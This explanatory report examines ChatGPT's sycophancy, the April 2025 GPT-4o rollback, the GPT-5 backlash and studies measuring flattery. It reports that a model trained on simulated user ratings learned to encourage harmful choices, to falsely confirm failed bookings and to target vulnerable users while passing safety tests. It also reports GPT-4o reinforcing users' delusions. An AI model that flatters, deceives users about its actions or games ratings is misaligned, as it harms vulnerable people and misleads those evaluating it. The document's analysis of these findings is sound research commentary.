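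The preference was also modest. The live chat's 0.46 points on a seven-point scale is equivalent to about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, much smaller than the gap of 0.4 assumed in the van example. If the flattering answer's rating in that example falls from 0.9 to 0.58 and nothing else changes, the ratings would need a weight of about 0.7 to put it ahead. But if the primary reward were 0.78 for the flattering answer and 0.80 for the other, a weight just over 0.2 would be enough.

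These rewards are invented, but they suggest where a weak preference for approval would matter most. A primary reward based on accuracy can easily separate a correct sum from a wrong one. It is less able to separate good from bad answers when someone asks whether to forgive a sister, so even a slight preference for approval could determine which answer the model learns to give. A company could then find no decline in its model's mathematics or coding while the model's personal advice got worse.

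### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model directly on thumbs-style feedback for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

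They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to try it.
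- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, even an extreme one.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking result also shows that rewarding ratings can produce faults other than flattery. The false confirmation pleases the user only because she can't see that the tool has failed, so a test for compliments or agreement could easily miss it.

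Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character and gave them this encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Average results would hide this behaviour almost completely. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

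The attempted remedies were unreliable. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real people do. They also admit that the advice chats were unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always enjoyed it and gave better ratings. In the main experiments the model learned from user ratings alone, with no primary reward to offset them, which corresponds to a ratings weight of 1 in the van example. OpenAI's mixture would have given ratings less weight. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can learn through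 training to identify and exploit a small group of users whose ratings favour harmful answers.

### Other explanations for the April model

The system prompt's instruction to match the user's vibe was in place long before the April complaints, so it can't explain a sudden change by itself. It might still have made the problem worse if a model newly trained to please people followed it more closely. Running the April model with and without the phrase would have tested this, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

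ChatGPT's new memory feature is a more plausible cause. Willison was already suspicious of it. OpenAI acknowledged that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested how information about a user affects replies. They gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, each preceded by a one-paragraph profile of an invented user. When the profile matched the sender, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase did not come merely from adding text.

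This shows that personal information can increase sycophancy without any retraining. But the profiles were complete and came immediately before the message. When the researchers put a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding between the two, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. ChatGPT's real memories may be less complete or less relevant, and the researchers call their study a stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in actual use.

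Memory and ratings could also reinforce each other. In the therapy experiment, the model needed background information to work out which users would reward encouragement, and a model with better memory would have more of it. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to use its memory this way, but the possibility fits OpenAI's suggestion that changes that looked harmless individually caused problems when combined.

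Another explanation is that OpenAI deliberately pursued engagement, or how often and how long people use a product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company "turned a dial" that increased usage but harmed some users. They trace its interest in usage figures to early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley told them that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research.

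There is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people to return, but not that anyone there chose flattery to bring them back. Some staff objected to the flattery before the launch, and the company withdrew the model within days. The reporting is more consistent with OpenAI valuing a usage figure and giving too little weight to the warning about how the model had achieved it.

The pursuit of engagement and the reward for ratings are also compatible explanations. The thumbs reward may explain how one candidate model became so flattering, and the usage figures help to explain why OpenAI released that candidate instead of another. Choosing the most popular of several models is a mild way of optimising for users' reactions, so OpenAI could remove the thumbs reward and still release a flattering model if one candidate happened to flatter more and people returned to it more often.

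Some of GPT-4o's flattery predated the April version, so none of these explanations needs to account for all of it. If the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in April, it can't have caused the earlier flattery, although it could have made the problem worse.

Some of that earlier flattery may have come from other reward signals. Companies also use language models to score answers, and this scoring can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for desirable values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

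They then trained a small Llama model with guides that promoted 20 such values and, separately, with guides that promoted their opposites. After 1,000 steps of training, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap appeared for every value and grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points by the end, which is still small. However, the researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, a company can end up rewarding undeserved agreement without using any ratings from users.

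### Short-term and long-term satisfaction

In its first post after the rollback, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The van's owner, for example, might give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic answer in spring and regret following it by autumn, but her rating would still count in the answer's favour. Williams and colleagues list such short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback can reward harmful behaviour.

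OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. A company that replaced thumbs data with return visits, which cover days or weeks instead of a single answer, might train its model to flatter just as much. The flattering April version did well on daily returns, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people more willing to come back.

Asking users for a rating some weeks later would catch some mistakes. A traveller learns that the assistant lied about her booking when she reaches the airport, and a van owner learns that her forecast was wrong when she can't finish the day's repairs. But people who receive bad advice about a quarrel may never find out. If a model persuades a man that he owes his brother no apology, and the brothers stop speaking, he may still believe weeks later that the advice was good and rate it highly, even though it harmed him.

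An assistant can also influence the later rating. In the advice chats simulated by Williams and colleagues, the model steered users towards harmful actions because users enjoyed those actions and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. A later rating measures satisfaction over a longer period, which is still not the same as the user's interests. OpenAI would also need to judge whether the advice was good, for example through an expert's assessment or a fact check, and give that judgement enough weight to override a satisfied user's rating.

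### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI still cared about usage after April. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said the company faced unprecedented competitive pressure and the safer new model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by year's end.

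On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited unnamed sources for its description of the memo and said Altman had not specified exactly which fixes should come first.

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes Altman as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious projects such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, the newspaper also reported that he wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

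Futurism took Altman's phrase about better use of user signals to mean relying on users' feedback instead of human professionals who check the model's output, to raise engagement even if the model became more sycophantic. That worry is plausible after April, but the phrase is too vague to confirm it. User signals could include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers or return visits. Better use could mean giving them more weight or discounting ratings that merely reward praise. The reporting shows that OpenAI still wanted to learn from users' reactions seven months after the rollback, but gives no figure for how much weight those reactions had relative to the company's other rewards.

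## GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and users ask for the old model back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it ChatGPT's default model, and retired eight older models from the website and app, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and when they reopened a GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 answered instead. Developers could still use the old models, including GPT-4o, through the API.

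OpenAI wanted to remove the menu users picked models from. Altman called it a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models, some quick and cheap and others slower and better at reasoning. A program called a router chose one for each prompt. According to VentureBeat, part of the router broke down for "a chunk of the day" at launch, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was.

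On Friday, Altman and members of the GPT-5 team took questions on Reddit. The biggest recurring theme was the loss of GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Around midday in California, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. OpenAI had done so by that evening, Quartz reported. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to Sunday, but Willison copied it into his blog on Friday, minutes after Altman made it.

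By Tuesday 12 August, everyone on a paid plan had GPT-4o in the menu again, while free users had to stay with GPT-5. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o, and said a warmer GPT-5 was coming. He also admitted that suddenly withdrawing the models people depended on for work had been "a mistake".

### What people complained about

Users complained about more than coldness, and the table gives an example of each main kind of complaint. Several come from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of posts on X. The fiction example comes from *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Reddit that paraphrases users to protect their identities. The examples of brevity and formality come from one Reddit user's post, which appears in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*.

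| Complaint | Example | Does it concern agreeableness? |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | The user expected a cheerful little paragraph and got "literally one sentence" | Partly, since brevity can seem cold |
| Formal tone | The same user called the reply "cut-and-dry corporate bs" | Yes |
| Lost companionship | "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" | Partly |
| Broken work habits | A creative professional lost a working "partner" without notice | Mostly not |
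| Weaker creative writing | GPT-5 pretended to have read a user's story | Mostly not |
| Routing faults and usage limits | GPT-5 gave poor answers while the router was broken | No |
| Lost choice | "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" | No |

Companionship is the hardest of these to classify. The person who wrote about Rui, a character they had named and talked to through GPT-4o, might have missed his warmth, his approval, or his familiar way of talking. People can grieve for a blunt friend too, so grief alone doesn't show that GPT-4o had been telling this person what they wanted to hear.

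The user who complained about fiction had used GPT-4o to criticise stories and valued it for pointing out symbolism, irony and subtext without being asked. GPT-5 invented details twice in one session. This user wanted a better critic, though a model can flatter an author by pointing out symbolism that isn't there.

Other users objected to GPT-5's attitude. In one of Lai's examples, a user accuses it of "consistently deflecting blame, ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands". Ignoring emotions could be a fault of tone, but deflecting blame concerns what the model claims. Making demands could be rudeness or useful pushback, depending on the conversation.

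The router also makes complaints about tone harder to interpret. Two people who called GPT-5 cold may have been talking to different models, and one person could have got a different model from one message to the next. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes split a single query between models, which would explain small contradictions within an answer.

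OpenAI's first fixes mostly addressed complaints unrelated to agreeableness. It repaired the router, doubled Plus subscribers' usage limits for GPT-5 and promised to show which model was answering. On 12 August it added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings so users could bypass the router, according to iAfrica.

### The #keep4o posts

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected every public English-language post on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers marked which of ten themes appeared in each post. Lai grouped the themes into two kinds of investment in GPT-4o.

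About 13% of posts showed what she calls instrumental dependency, meaning the writer relied on GPT-4o as a tool, usually for work. About 27% showed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated it as a companion. About 6% showed both. Most posts (59%) matched none of the ten themes, so attachment was common but far from universal, even among people campaigning for the model's return.

Only 55 posts (3.7%) matched the theme of productivity. Most of the others counted in the 13% figure qualified through a theme called "personal relevance" (143 posts), which covers confidence, validation and feeling understood. Validation is much closer to agreeableness than to productivity. Lai's data therefore contain less evidence about broken work habits than the 13% figure suggests, and more about how GPT-4o made people feel.

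Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a public campaign. She suspected that the forced switch caused this, and tested the idea with three lists of words and phrases. The first covered language about losing a choice, such as "without warning" and "forced". The second covered protests about rights, such as demands for consent or a voice in decisions. The third covered relational protest, such as talk of grief, friendship or betrayal.

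She compared the groups using risk ratios. A risk ratio of 2 means that a given kind of protest was twice as common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice as in the others. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Wording about lost choice | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.85 (1.28–2.68) | 1.44 (0.91–2.28) |
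| Explicit or coercive | 2.05 (1.42–2.97) | 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

Of the posts that said OpenAI had forced the change on users, 27.7% also protested about rights, such as by demanding a say in the matter, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Lai found no clear link between this wording and relational protest, such as mourning the old model.

The doubled rate for explicit wording depends on very few posts. Lai divided the 72 posts in that group by how strongly they were worded. Of the 41 that said users couldn't choose but didn't use the language of force, 14.6% protested about rights, almost exactly the usual rate. Of the 31 that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6%) protested about rights. Lai treats this jump as suggestive.

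The word lists are also crude. The list for lost choice caught only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice, so the comparison group included many people making the same complaint in other words. This may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. The two readers had already rated every post for lost choice and rights-based protest, so Lai could have calculated the ratios from those ratings instead.

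The association is also partly circular, because Lai's lists overlap in meaning even though she kept them separate. Her examples of coercive language include "removed without consent", and her examples of rights-based protest include "consent". Someone who complains that OpenAI took away a choice will naturally ask for it back, so the association partly shows that people complained consistently.

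In her abstract and conclusion, Lai describes the removal of choice as a catalyst that turned individual grievances into collective protest, but in her method section she treats the results only as associations. These associations can't show that a gentler transition would have prevented the campaign, but they fit the simpler idea that some users wanted to choose which model they talked to, which a warmer GPT-5 wouldn't have let them do.

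### Reddit before and after GPT-5

Rahimzadeh and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, gathered 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities devoted to AI products. They used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and to classify the writer's attitude to them as positive, neutral or negative. In a check on 150 posts, its labels matched those of the majority of three human readers 82% of the time.

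For each OpenAI release, the researchers compared posts about OpenAI's models from the 46 days before with those from the 46 days after. The GPT-5 result therefore comes from 16,694 posts rather than the whole collection.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
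| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 points | −4.3 points |

Attitudes to OpenAI's models had been getting worse for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, which would account for less than one point of the rise in negative posts after GPT-5. The rise was also by far the largest for any OpenAI release with more than a few dozen posts before it, so something about this launch did go badly on Reddit.

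Users' opinions partly recovered after GPT-5.1 was released. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as de-escalation rather than enthusiasm, because the big complaints about GPT-5 declined while smaller ones grew. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 can't simply be added together, because each set compares a release with the weeks just before it, and the weeks before GPT-5.1 already included the unhappiness about GPT-5.

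The researchers also had a language model sort posts by theme, which helps to show what people were unhappy about. After GPT-5, these themes gained the largest shares of discussion:

- declining performance (+9.3 points);
- disappointment that the model didn't live up to the hype (+8.8);
- unexpected downgrades or changes of version (+7.4);
- the removal of features (+6.8);
- inconsistent behaviour (+5.9).

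None of them is specifically about warmth. Posts describing a model as a personal companion fell by 4.1 points, as did posts about creative collaboration. The drop doesn't mean that companionship was unimportant, because when the researchers read samples of the posts, they found people mourning GPT-4o as a companion in posts categorized under removed features. People who had just lost a companion may also have stopped writing about how helpful it was.

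A more important limit is that the researchers left out posts that mentioned more than one model, to avoid confusion about which one the writer was judging. This would have excluded any post that named both GPT-5 and GPT-4o and called GPT-5 colder. A post that praised GPT-4o without naming its successor could count as positive, even if its writer was furious with OpenAI. The sentiment figures therefore measure the mood around OpenAI's models as a whole and are a poor guide to how people compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.

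### Japanese and English reactions

The smallest study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), covered the earliest reactions. It analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. More than 90% came from X, and the rest from Reddit and YouTube comments. Naito found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The odds of attachment were almost six times as high in the Japanese posts, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 12.1.

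Japanese users wrote more often about losing a friend or partner, while English speakers also joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised how it had handled the change. Only five English posts and one Japanese post mainly compared the models' performance. In the Delft results, by contrast, complaints about performance grew most. The difference may be partly because Naito searched for terms such as "4o", which would find people talking about the model they had lost.

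Naito attributes the gap between languages to culture, citing research that people in East Asia tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships. He may be right, but he did not measure how these users saw themselves. Japanese and English speakers may also use X differently, or have used GPT-4o for different things. A third of the English posts fell into a miscellaneous category that often contained memes and in-jokes, and some of the users who joked may still have been attached to the model.

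Naito's method also made him more likely to find attachment. He put each post into one category, and when a post was ambiguous, he chose the category with the stronger emotional tone. He and GPT-5 Thinking, a version of the model people were protesting about, sorted the posts separately, and he settled the 27 disagreements himself. He describes filtering out spam and duplicates but doesn't describe selecting posts at random. The difference between languages in this sample is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages would mean little outside the sample.

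### What the posts can show

About 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Platformer. Lai's 381 accounts had chosen to post publicly in English under a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. Few people who liked GPT-5 would have used that hashtag, and people who hadn't noticed the change had no reason to post. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts. The 27% figure for attachment is a proportion of posts, so it can't be used to estimate how many users were attached to GPT-4o.

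Public posts can still establish that a kind of reaction exists, and these show beyond reasonable doubt that some people were deeply distressed. Posts can also reveal complaints that a company hadn't thought to test for. But people write posts for an audience, and Lai acknowledges that they may exaggerate grief or outrage to make a point. Supporters of this campaign were making a demand, so they had good reason to write movingly.

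Timing is another problem. On the same day, OpenAI changed the model, its tone, the length of its answers and the way ChatGPT chose a model, and it removed the alternatives. The router that chose the model then broke. Naito collected posts on the next two days, when people were reacting to all of this, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, however many posts it includes.

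On the second day of the protest, Altman promised to return GPT-4o to Plus subscribers, so most of the nine days Lai studied came after that promise. In some of the posts she collected, users thank OpenAI. The Delft team's 46 days also include OpenAI's early changes to GPT-5's personality, so the figures may understate how strongly people felt about the original version of GPT-5.

Some of the anger may have been about change itself. Platformer compares ChatGPT with Google Docs, whose staff had learned to add features slowly because users hate it when familiar ones move. People had spent a year learning how GPT-4o responded, and many would have found any replacement worse for a while. If so, complaints should have faded as users adjusted. Complaints did become less common around GPT-5.1, but they would also have declined if GPT-5.1 were simply a better model.

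It would help to know which model people chose once they had both and a working router. Altman said OpenAI would watch GPT-4o usage to decide how long to keep the model. Those usage figures would exclude free users, but they would include people who never posted.

### Did users want quality or flattery?

There is a good case that the protest was mainly a judgement of quality. The router had failed, and complaints about performance grew most on Reddit. According to Gizmodo, users also reported that GPT-5 fumbled basic questions and broke their workflows. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better". Some users also wanted o3 back, and one of Lai's examples praises both o3 and GPT-4o for creativity. OpenAI had not withdrawn o3 for flattering people, so a wish for flattery is a weak explanation for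 why users missed it.

Early expert reviews were favourable. Quartz quotes Willison calling GPT-5 "my new favorite model", but he used ChatGPT mainly for research and coding, and admitted that he would not know how to test emotional nuance. He highlighted a Reddit comment from someone who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and did not need a professional coding model. GPT-5 could have been better for Willison's work but worse for users like the commenter.

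On this view, a reply's tone is part of its quality. The Reddit user who received a one-sentence reply had turned to GPT-4o during flashbacks and while coping with homelessness. A longer, gentler reply might have helped that person more without agreeing with anything false.

GPT-4o's history is some evidence that users who wanted it back missed its flattery. Altman had called even the version that OpenAI restored in April too sycophantic. In August, Information Age described GPT-4o as known for "its agreeable and often flattering responses". A moderator of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI models, told the magazine that GPT-4o was the community's most popular model.

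OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT's behaviour partly to correct this fault. In a post days before the launch, which Willison quotes, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It wanted ChatGPT to help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, without answering for them. According to Platformer, the company also said GPT-5 was less sycophantic. If so, people who had enjoyed GPT-4o's approval would have found GPT-5 colder even if its advice was better.

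Users might not have described what they missed as flattery, since many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mistook flattery for fairness. Someone who made the same mistake would sincerely say that GPT-4o understood them better. The posts Lai studied contain plenty of language consistent with this, including praise for support without judgement, and validation was a far more common theme in them than productivity.

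This is a plausible explanation for some of the attachment, but the posts don't confirm it. Only some of what people told GPT-4o would have called for disagreement. The quality explanation has more direct evidence, at least for the wider unhappiness on Reddit. The question is unresolved for the people who had lost a companion, because they described how GPT-4o made them feel and rarely showed what it had agreed with. Answering it requires giving both models the same mistaken claims and bad plans and seeing which ones each model approves.

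## What tests found in GPT-4o and its successors

### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI published its evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a launch-day report on the model's training and safety tests. To reduce sycophancy, the company used post-training, which it said affects a model's answers more than a system prompt does. It took conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal.

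OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's quick model, which answered most questions in ChatGPT, scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI also sampled answers from early A/B tests. For free users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the quick model's answers than in GPT-4o's, and for paying users it was 75% less common. The company called these A/B figures preliminary.

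The falls are large, but OpenAI didn't publish the scoring rules. A score of 0.145 could mean that about one GPT-4o answer in seven was sycophantic, or that the average answer was slightly sycophantic. The live figures also have no starting rate. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of answers sycophantic if the rate started at 10%, but about 0.3% if it started at 1%.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and may have used the same scoring method to judge the result. If the method detects compliments but not approval expressed without them, training would remove only the compliments, and the test would still show an improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned in Fortune in May that training might only teach a model to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious.

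The score also doesn't measure excessive disagreement. A model that contradicted everybody would probably score close to zero, so a low score can't rule out an overcorrection.

On 8 May 2025, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler also asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them before the April launch, and whether the rollback had really fixed the model. In his post on the forum LessWrong, he raises these questions and links to his newsletter for the rest, so the post itself is not evidence of overcorrection. To show overcorrection, a tester would have to give the restored model both sound and mistaken claims and find that it objected to the sound ones more often than the April version had.

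### A comparison on the ChatGPT website

Researchers usually test models through the API, where they can automate the work. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), mostly at Princeton University, also tested the ChatGPT website, with research assistants copying every message across by hand. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, possible mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas. They tried each opening message once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-5, both on the website and through the API.

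Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and to let the assistant lead it into delusional thinking, but not to start such thinking itself. Two undergraduates graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, rating each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). Each score below is a behaviour's total rating per reply, averaged across replies. A reply with one strong instance and one mild one totals 4.

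| Behaviour | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All harmful behaviour** | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalation | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Overt praise | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| **All protective behaviour** | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
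| De-escalation | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 1.63 |
| Redirection to safer topics | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.29 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| Pushback | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

Kirgis and colleagues label the row for praise "sycophancy", but delusion reinforcement, which includes treating a delusional premise as true, is also a form of sycophancy.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Nearly half of the improvement came from less delusion reinforcement, and only about a sixth from less praise. Escalation, or raising the emotional or narrative stakes, fell by 84%, while praise fell by 53%. The drop in praise alone would understate how much GPT-5's handling of delusions had changed.

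Pushback rose only from 0.31 to 0.44, a difference small enough relative to the standard errors (0.09 and 0.16) that it could be chance. GPT-5 still praised the simulated user more than it objected. It could reinforce delusions much less without objecting much more because a model can also suggest sleep, change the subject or simply not develop the idea.

GPT-4o's worst replies helped the user build on a false idea. In a conversation about vaccines, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, then a fake internal response denying everything. GPT-5 had odder lapses, including a conversation in which it kept urging the user to seek help until the user claimed to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at a hospital. GPT-5 responded positively, as if these claims were true, even though the user kept chatting throughout.

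Kirgis and colleagues overstate one result when they write that GPT-5 showed sycophancy on almost every turn. GPT-5 scored 0.78 for praise, but that score reflects how strong the praise was as well as how often it occurred. The model could have scored 0.78 by giving mild praise in about four replies out of five or strong praise in about one out of four.

### How much the graders agreed

The two students often disagreed about individual replies. The correlation between their scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship, was 0.68 for referrals to outside help, 0.22 for pushback, 0.21 for praise and 0.09 for harmful advice. Scoring praise and pushback takes more judgement than checking whether a reply mentions a crisis line.

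One student noted that GPT-5, used through the API, consistently challenged the user's conspiracy claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. Such responses are hard to grade because graders might disagree about whether the opening is courtesy or agreement.

The main comparison is more reliable than these correlations suggest. Each average covers 280 replies, which reduces the effect of random disagreement between graders. The main results also held whichever student's grades the researchers used, and when GPT-5 graded the replies. But averaging doesn't help if the graders had different ideas of what counts as pushback. The finding that GPT-4o behaved worse overall is therefore much more reliable than any precise claim about how much GPT-5 pushed back.

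### When and where the difference appeared

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often over a whole conversation, but at different points. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn, then less often. GPT-5 made few referrals at first and more as the conversation went on, which is better if users' beliefs are getting more extreme. One student wrote that GPT-4o had calmed things down for five turns before it "started to escalate rapidly" after the seventh.

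The results also varied by topic. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour outweighed its protective behaviour in all five website conversations about conspiracies, but in only two of the five about mania or psychosis. In open-ended intellectual conversations, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. The threefold difference may not apply to ordinary use.

The simulated user may also have made the difference look larger than it would be with real people. Kimi K2 was instructed to follow the assistant's lead, so one encouraging reply could produce a more deluded message, which invited another encouraging reply. A stubborn or sceptical person might not have gone along. On the other hand, real conversations can last far longer than 20 turns and may draw on memories of earlier conversations. The researchers excluded such memories by using ChatGPT's temporary chats.

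### Why the website and the API gave different answers

GPT-4o did much worse through the API, where it referred people to outside help about a fortieth as often as on the website. GPT-5 differed less between the two and did somewhat better through the API. Kirgis and colleagues used the model names that OpenAI provided for testing ChatGPT's behaviour. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name for GPT-5 refers to the version currently in ChatGPT.

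The website may add a system prompt, safety filters and tools to the same underlying model, and it may also switch models. OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and the researchers found no sign that this happened through the API. Some of the good replies they credited to GPT-4o on the website may therefore have come from its successor. This would fit GPT-4o's better results in conversations about mania and psychosis, and one student remarked that one such GPT-4o conversation "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5". If the website switched models often, the comparison made there understates the difference between the two models.

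Results for the chat version of GPT-5 also changed between August and October 2025. Kirgis and colleagues adapted their method from Spiral-Bench, a test by their co-author Sam Paech. According to The Decoder, Spiral-Bench runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns, with Kimi K2 as the user and GPT-5 as the judge. On the 14 prompts that both studies used, the chat version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in mid-August. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model in early October, protective behaviour far outweighed harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the simulated user or the judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

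Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as a warning about companies changing a model without renaming it. In this case, OpenAI disclosed a likely cause. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, says that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to recognise and support people in distress, and claims that this work cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The update came at about the time of the second test, though Kirgis and colleagues don't give the exact days of the test.

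The August figures are surprising because GPT-5 did very well in Spiral-Bench's published ranking. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 both scored over 86 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. The most likely explanation is that two models were called GPT-5. According to the system card, API users who chose GPT-5 got the reasoning model, while the chat version had a separate name.

Users complained in August that GPT-5 was cold. At that time its chat version, at least through the API, still mostly went along with a deluded user. The version that Kirgis and colleagues found to be much safer was probably the October one. If ChatGPT's website behaved like the API in August, many users were calling a model cold even though it still rarely challenged them, and its coldness would have been mainly in its tone or the length of its replies. Nobody ran the website test in August, so this is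 an inference.

### Did GPT-5 lose empathy?

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint about lost empathy more directly. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, each with ten messages, about mental health or companionship. The researchers ran every conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of GPT-5. They had included o4-mini by mistake and kept it. An automated grader scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures, including these three:

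| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

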